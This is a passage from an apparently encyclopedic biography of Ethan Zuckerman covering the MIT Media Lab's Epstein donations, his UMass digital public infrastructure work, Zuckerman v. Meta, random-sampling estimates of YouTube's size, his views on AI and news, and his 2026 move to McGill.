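Other colleagues decided to stay. Zuckerman said some of them believed they finally had a chance to fix the lab's deep structural problems, while others needed the lab to build careers that might one day give them the same freedom he had. He said he respected both groups. Hundreds of faculty, students and alumni signed a petition supporting Ito. Ito resigned on 7 September, the day after *The New Yorker* reported that he and other staff had concealed the extent of Epstein's involvement.

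Events at the lab before the scandal partly support the case for staying. Ito stopped inviting Epstein to campus after staff complained in late 2017, and in February 2019 staff began returning a $25,000 gift before telling Ito. One of them argued that keeping it would insult the #MeToo campaigners who had won the Disobedience Prize. But staff had been raising doubts about Epstein since March 2013, and when the 2017 complaint reached Ito, he replied that the woman who made it "can have input but she shouldn't be deciding". Those who stayed could make a difference, but it took years and depended on the director's willingness to listen.

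### The Goodwin Procter inquiry

MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate and published the findings on 10 January 2020. The lawyers held 73 interviews and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and other documents, though they had limited access to text messages, deleted emails and accounts outside MIT. The Tech's *Goodwin Procter report says senior members of MIT's administration approved Epstein's donations* notes that the firm had worked for MIT before. A second firm that had never worked for MIT reviewed the evidence and agreed with the findings.

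*Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten gifts from Epstein between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000. Nine of them, worth $750,000, came after his 2008 conviction. Of that $750,000, the Media Lab received $525,000 in six gifts from 2013 to 2017, and the other $225,000 supported a professor outside the lab. The Associated Press put the Media Lab's annual funding at about $75 million, so the sums were small for the lab, but Ito hoped for millions more.

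The lawyers also answered the question Zuckerman had asked in August. Three of MIT's vice presidents had learned in June 2013 that Epstein was a convicted sex offender, and one of them was at first ready to return his money. After Ito objected, they agreed to accept gifts that were anonymous, relatively small and unrestricted. MIT applied these limits loosely. By December 2014 the treasurer was willing to take seven-figure gifts, though Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at a time. Of his gifts to the Media Lab, $425,000 went to support two particular researchers.

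The lawyers concluded that accepting the gifts broke no MIT policy, because MIT had none on controversial donors, but they called the decision to accept them the result of "collective and significant errors in judgment". Epstein had visited the campus at least nine times, and the lawyers found no evidence that the central administration knew of any visit. They also found that MIT's president had no part in approving the gifts and did not know of them at the time.

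The report covers Zuckerman's warning in one sentence, which says he told the investigators that after learning of Epstein's visits to the lab in 2013, he had pulled Ito aside and urged him to end the relationship. *The New Yorker* also dated the conversation to 2013, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Bookmarked How an Élite University Research Center Concealed Its Relationship*. Zuckerman's own statement says 2014. Both dates probably refer to the same conversation, since all three accounts come from him and he mentions only one. The warning failed whichever date is right, because the Media Lab accepted at least $125,000 from Epstein afterwards.

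Others besides Zuckerman were ignored. In its statement on the findings, MIT's Executive Committee commended people in the Media Lab and central administration who had warned against the gifts, and regretted that nobody with the authority to stop the gifts had done so.

On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages from its Epstein files. The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) reported more correspondence between Epstein and people connected with MIT, and a 2014 trust document that named MIT as a possible beneficiary, with the money intended for student financial aid. It still put Epstein's donations at $850,000. The newspaper first listed Zuckerman among those with ties to Epstein, then removed him on 6 February. It explained in a correction that his name appears in both the 2020 report and the new files,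 but he was not directly involved with Epstein.

In March, Ito (2026) responded to the renewed coverage. He expressed regret for the concern his emails had caused, said he had never seen evidence of Epstein's crimes, and pointed out that senior administrators had approved the donations. He also announced he would give up two advisory roles with the Japanese government at the end of the month.

Ito is right about the approval, and right that it was false to claim MIT had barred Epstein as a donor. But his statement omits the campus visits and the warnings from Zuckerman and the staff. He also says the inquiry confirmed that he had broken no laws or policies. The lawyers explicitly said this about the senior administrators, but about the gifts they said only that MIT had no policy for them to violate.

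### The end of the Center

The Center for Civic Media closed when Zuckerman left in 2020 because the Media Lab treated it as his own research group and followed its usual rule of ending a group when its leader leaves. The lab had made an exception in 2011, when Knight's funding continued after the founders left and gave MIT a reason to look for a new director. The staff and students held a wake in August and agreed to think of the Center as a diaspora, since many of them were running similar projects elsewhere.

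Media Cloud survived because it had never belonged to the Center alone. Harvard was already a partner, and in 2017 the project had taken on a nonprofit, the Media Ecosystems Analysis Group, to handle its money and daily operations. From 2021 that group ran Media Cloud jointly with Northeastern University, where Bhargava had gone, and Zuckerman's new Initiative at Amherst.

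## UMass Amherst, digital public infrastructure and the move to McGill, 2020–2026

Zuckerman announced in April 2020, during his last year at MIT, that he would move to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He wanted to teach at a state university, preferably in western Massachusetts, where he has spent his entire adult life. He first spent the autumn as a visiting scholar at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that researches and litigates free speech issues. The pandemic kept him at home in the Berkshires, so he met his new colleagues on Zoom.

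He taught his first class at UMass in February 2021. Zuckerman has appointments in public policy, communication and computer science. He also founded the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure (iDPI), a research group that studies and builds alternatives to the commercial internet. (He often calls it an Institute.)

### The case for public money

In "The Internet's Original Sin", Zuckerman had hoped that people would pay for the websites they used, but by 2020 he was arguing for public support. On his website, he describes his essay "The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure" as a vision of an internet built on "civic engagement rather than private profit".

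"Digital public infrastructure" more commonly refers to the systems a state provides for proving identity and moving money, such as India's Aadhaar identity numbers and its UPI payment network. Governments and development agencies use the term in this sense, while Zuckerman uses it for online spaces where people talk and find information, and the tools for using them. His kind of infrastructure has to attract its users, because a state can't make people enjoy a social network the way it can require them to have an identity number.

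In *Civic Information Architecture* (Zuckerman 2026), an essay in *Dædalus*, he starts from what advertising fails to pay for, and his main example is local news. American newspapers employed more than 365,000 people in 2005 and fewer than 100,000 in 2023. They still supplied nearly 60% of local news stories, according to a 2019 study he cites, and the most successful online-only outlets cover national or specialist subjects.

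Social networks have attracted private money easily, but their owners decide what people see. In 2020 Twitter and Facebook began labelling Donald Trump's posts and briefly blocked a newspaper story about Joe Biden's son. They removed Trump's accounts after the Capitol riot in January 2021. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and reversed much of this. When Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to share revenue with news publishers, Meta, which owns Facebook, blocked news in Canada instead.

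Zuckerman's model for an alternative is public broadcasting. *Our Common Purpose*, a 2020 report on American democracy that he helped write for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, suggested publicly supported social networks on the same model. He has also proposed taxing advertising that tracks people, the business model he criticizes, to fund competitors to it.

Zuckerman wants public support without a single state-run network. He places much of his hope in decentralised systems such as Mastodon, whose software anyone can run on their own server. Each server has its own rules and funding, and people on one can read posts from another. The members of one server, social.coop, govern and fund it themselves. A server's owner who objects to what another server allows can stop exchanging posts with it, as many did when the white nationalist network Gab adopted Mastodon. Users who dislike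 their server's rules can move to another. Zuckerman admits that this arrangement confuses people and requires more thought than joining Instagram.

The defunding of American public broadcasting has since become an argument against the plan. In July 2025 the Trump administration rescinded more than $1 billion of its funding, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had distributed federal money since 1967, shut down the following January. Zuckerman concedes that local social networks funded in the same way would have lost their money too. Decentralisation offers some protection, because a government can't defund servers with many different funders by cancelling a single budget, but it doesn't replace the lost money.

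The lack of users is a harder problem, because more money may not solve it. Zuckerman quotes estimates of 4.5 billion monthly visitors for Twitter, which Musk renamed X, and 148 million for Bluesky, its best-known decentralised rival. The first figure must count visits, since 4.5 billion people would be more than half the world's population. He accepts that explicitly civic networks are hard to build because most people's lives do not revolve around politics.

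His answer is what he calls "latent civic networks", which people join for other reasons and can use for civic purposes when needed. Front Porch Forum, an email-based network for neighbours in Vermont, mostly carries notices about tag sales and lost pets. It became important during the floods of 2023, and the next year Vermont's public broadcaster used it to help collect several hundred comments from each county about what its election coverage should address. This is good evidence that a local network for everyday notices can become useful in an emergency, but weaker evidence for new public spending, since Vermonters had already joined this one for other reasons. His other main example, a newspaper's discussion platform for University of Arizona sports fans, has not yet proved useful on a civic question.

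### *The Field Guide to Social Media* and Gobo

Zuckerman and Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci, then a research fellow at the Knight Institute, looked for social networks that already worked differently from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In 2021 they published the results as an illustrated ebook, arranged like a naturalist's field guide. It sorts networks by their "logics", roughly each network's assumptions about money, rules and purpose.

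They then expanded it into a book for MIT Press and posted draft chapters online. One chapter of the *Field Guide to Social Media* argues that the work of running a small platform is mainly social, whereas big platforms spend most of their effort on technology. If that is right, free software will save a public network less than supporters might hope, because the network will still need people to welcome members and settle disputes. The chapter on advertising is milder than Zuckerman's 2014 essay, but objects that unregulated advertising often sets a platform's interests against its users'. Zuckerman's website gave autumn 2026 as the publication date, and McGill was already listing the *Field Guide* among his books that August.

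Gobo, iDPI's feed reader, is for people who are staying on the big platforms. It gathers posts from social networks and lets users decide which topics and people they see most. Such software is called middleware because it sits between a person and a platform. Zuckerman wrote a paper, "Improving Social Media with Middleware", with Isaac Brickman, a UMass undergraduate. The research came from Brickman's honours thesis, Zuckerman writes in *Recent Writing, as of March 2026*.

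An obvious weakness of middleware is that platforms can block it. Companies have been restricting the interfaces that outside programs use to collect posts, and they can threaten developers who find another way to get them.

### *Zuckerman v. Meta*

Louis Barclay, a British developer, made a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which let Facebook users empty their news feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. Users stayed friends with the people they unfollowed. In 2021 Facebook sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and he took the tool down to avoid a lawsuit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*.

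Zuckerman wanted to release a similar extension, Unfollow Everything 2.0, and expected the same response. On 1 May 2024 the Knight Institute sued Meta on his behalf in a federal court in California, asking the court to rule in advance that the law protected him.

He relied on Section 230, the American law best known for shielding online services from liability for what their users post. Another provision of the law, which Congress wrote with filtering software in mind, protects people who give others the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. Zuckerman argued that a Facebook user may find the news feed objectionable and that an extension that empties it is a means of restricting access, so Meta cannot hold the developer liable.

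On 22 November 2024 the court dismissed the case because the tool did not yet exist. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman could sue again after building the tool, but the court did not decide whether his reading of Section 230 was correct. A developer who wants an answer must therefore first build such a tool and take the legal risk that deterred Barclay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms* page lists the dismissal as the lawsuit's final status.

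### Counting YouTube

iDPI's best-known research began with a failed attempt to study harmful speech. In 2021 the group obtained a sample of YouTube channels that someone had already flagged as extremist, and found that even there the language it was looking for was hard to find. It could not work out how common such speech was on YouTube as a whole, because the company did not publish the number of videos it hosted. In *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (2026), Zuckerman and Ryan McGrady recall their shock that so important a website did not disclose such a basic fact.

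Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, which stands for a number between zero and 2⁶⁴, or about 18.4 quintillion. YouTube appears to assign these numbers at random. Anyone who tries random identifiers and records which ones lead to videos can therefore estimate the total:

number of videos ≈ 2⁶⁴ × (videos found ÷ identifiers tried)

If one in 1.2 billion possible identifiers leads to a video, for example, YouTube has about 15 billion videos. Zuckerman calls the method "drunk dialing" in his blog post *How big is YouTube?*. It was practical only because Jason Baumgartner, a member of the team, found shortcuts that made it about 32,000 times as efficient. One shortcut relied on YouTube's search engine ignoring capitalization, which lets a single search cover many identifiers.

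A university computing cluster still took months to find the roughly 10,000 videos in the first sample, which McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) described in *Dialing for Videos*. The random error in a count that large is only about 1%, so any serious error would have to come from the search method. The team then used this sample to check a faster method that other researchers had proposed in 2011. That method searches for a few random letters, which can find videos whose identifiers contain a hyphen because YouTube indexes those identifiers by the part before the hyphen. The two methods gave similar results, and the faster one takes hours.

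By mid-2024 the team estimated that YouTube had about 15 billion public videos. For its 20th birthday in 2025, YouTube announced that people had uploaded more than 20 billion videos. The team ran its estimate again the next day and got 19.4 billion. YouTube did not say whether it was counting private or deleted videos, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing, but they are close enough to suggest that the method works.

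The median video had 41 views, and 4% of videos had none. Another 4% had more than 10,000, and most of what people watch probably comes from this group. English was the most common language, at 28%, and about 20 languages each accounted for at least 1%.

McGrady led the team in watching a thousand of the videos. They included condo board meetings, homework assignments, classified ads and birthday parties, and many uploaders clearly weren't seeking a large audience. Zuckerman and McGrady compare YouTube to a collection of about 100,000 photographs in a Budapest archive, which a state photo lab had rejected as faulty between 1985 and 1988. The collection documents everyday life in late socialist Hungary all the better because nobody selected the photographs for that purpose. Zuckerman and McGrady call YouTube a similar "accidental archive" and want institutions to preserve random samples of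 it.

The idea extends Zuckerman's old complaint about news coverage, since most research on YouTube focuses on popular videos. It also complicates his argument for public infrastructure, because a commercial company is storing, for free, billions of videos that almost nobody watches. The best reply is that YouTube has not promised to keep them. GeoCities, which like Tripod hosted home pages for free, closed in 2009, and volunteers rushed to save what they could.

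Uploaders did not agree to become part of an archive, and many may not know that strangers can find their videos. iDPI therefore publishes totals on a website, TubeStats, and plans to share full samples only with researchers who accept privacy rules. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the ways others have used the figures. One team combined them with disclosures required by European law to compare the amount of video per moderator across languages.

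iDPI also found, unexpectedly, that Hindi videos are much newer and shorter than those in English, Spanish or Russian, and get more likes per view. The group suspects that many Hindi speakers use public videos to keep in touch with friends and family, and is testing this through interviews and by studying the videos.

The method may not last. *TubeCensus* (2026), a rival attempt to count YouTube channels, argues that random guessing requires a lot of computing, cannot capture historical trends and stops working if YouTube changes its systems. The faster search largely solves the computing problem. The last problem is serious, because YouTube has been blocking automated searches more aggressively. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to companies that scrape videos to train AI models.

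### Views on artificial intelligence

Zuckerman's concerns about AI mostly extend his concerns about platforms. In 2026 he renamed his course from "Fixing Social Media" to "Fixing Platform Power" to include chatbots. He has written often about AI in his monthly column for the British magazine *Prospect*. At a UMass conference in April 2025, he explored whether the technology has a politics built into it, and he said in *AIxDemocracy* that he was still "wrestling with" the question (Zuckerman 2025).

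Some of his scepticism has dated quickly. A column from late 2025 had a warning in its headline that chatbots "may not get better", but they improved greatly over the next year. By March 2026 he was writing that AI had been transforming programming, and worrying about how to keep teaching students the thinking they need to catch its mistakes.

His most developed argument, in the *Dædalus* essay, concerns news. Search engines now answer many questions with an AI-written summary. In a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, only 8% of users who saw such a summary clicked a search result, and 1% clicked a link inside the summary. News sites lose visits and the advertising income that pays reporters. Eventually, he argues, AI companies would have no fresh reporting to summarise. One possible remedy he discusses is a compulsory licence, under which these companies would have to pay the news industry.

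His prediction assumes that AI cannot do the reporting itself, a task he describes as far beyond existing systems. That assumption is becoming less safe as AI improves, though a lot of local reporting depends on attending meetings and persuading people to talk.

He is also interested in "sovereign AI", the idea that countries should build AI systems on servers and data they control. He hopes that debate about AI as a public good will spread to search engines and social media. This repeats his public broadcasting argument, but the problems of funding and government control are greater for AI. A few hundred members can pay for a Mastodon server but not a data centre, and a government that controls a chatbot could influence its answers.

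He was gloomier on 23 October 2026, when he spoke at McGill alongside Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate. He said that in two years AI had gone from possibly transforming the public sphere to having "thoroughly transformed" it, and he disliked the results. DeWolf (2026), in *The social media landscape looks grim*, reports his claim that investment on the present scale can pay off only if AI replaces a third of human workers. Zuckerman said the companies themselves describe this as their bet. DeWolf gives no calculation for the figure, which is better read as a warning than a forecast. Zuckerman told the audience, "We need a public sphere based on our values," and still proposed publicly supported infrastructure as the remedy.

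### The McGill chair

On 27 August 2026 McGill University in Montreal named Zuckerman the first Eddie Goldenberg Research Chair of Canada in the Digital Public Sphere. He will join the Max Bell School of Public Policy and work at its Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy with the director, Taylor Owen. The Canadian government is paying for the chair through a $1 billion programme to attract leading researchers. Canada had "poached" 48 academics from the United States, according to a *Financial Times* headline that Zuckerman quoted on his blog. He called his own move a "personal contribution to the US/Canada trade war".

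American research funding was shrinking at the time. By July 2026 the National Science Foundation had funded 59% fewer grants than by the same point in 2024, according to the watchdog Grant Witness, cited in the New England News Collaborative's *Why a UMass researcher is among the dozens leaving the U.S* (2026). Zuckerman may have been less exposed to the cuts than laboratory scientists, since the YouTube and TikTok work was supported by private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Knight.

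He put at least as much weight on politics as on money. At the October event he said that federal funding had become politicised and that restrictions on international exchange were doing moral as well as financial damage. He complained that American universities could no longer bring in the colleagues they wanted. He described Canada as "a functioning open society", and in McGill's announcement he praised its willingness to fund research that challenges commercial and political threats to democracy. His own work does this by examining the power of American and Chinese technology companies. His salary and research will now depend more directly on the kind of public funding he recommends, and on future Canadian governments continuing to provide it.

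He is due to start at McGill in June 2027. McGill gives his years as director of iDPI as 2020 to 2027 and names no successor. The Center for Civic Media closed when he left MIT, but parts of iDPI could more easily survive his departure. Its sampling code is public, and Zheng and colleagues, including Zuckerman, wrote in July 2026 that their team would keep maintaining TubeStats and its TikTok counterpart.
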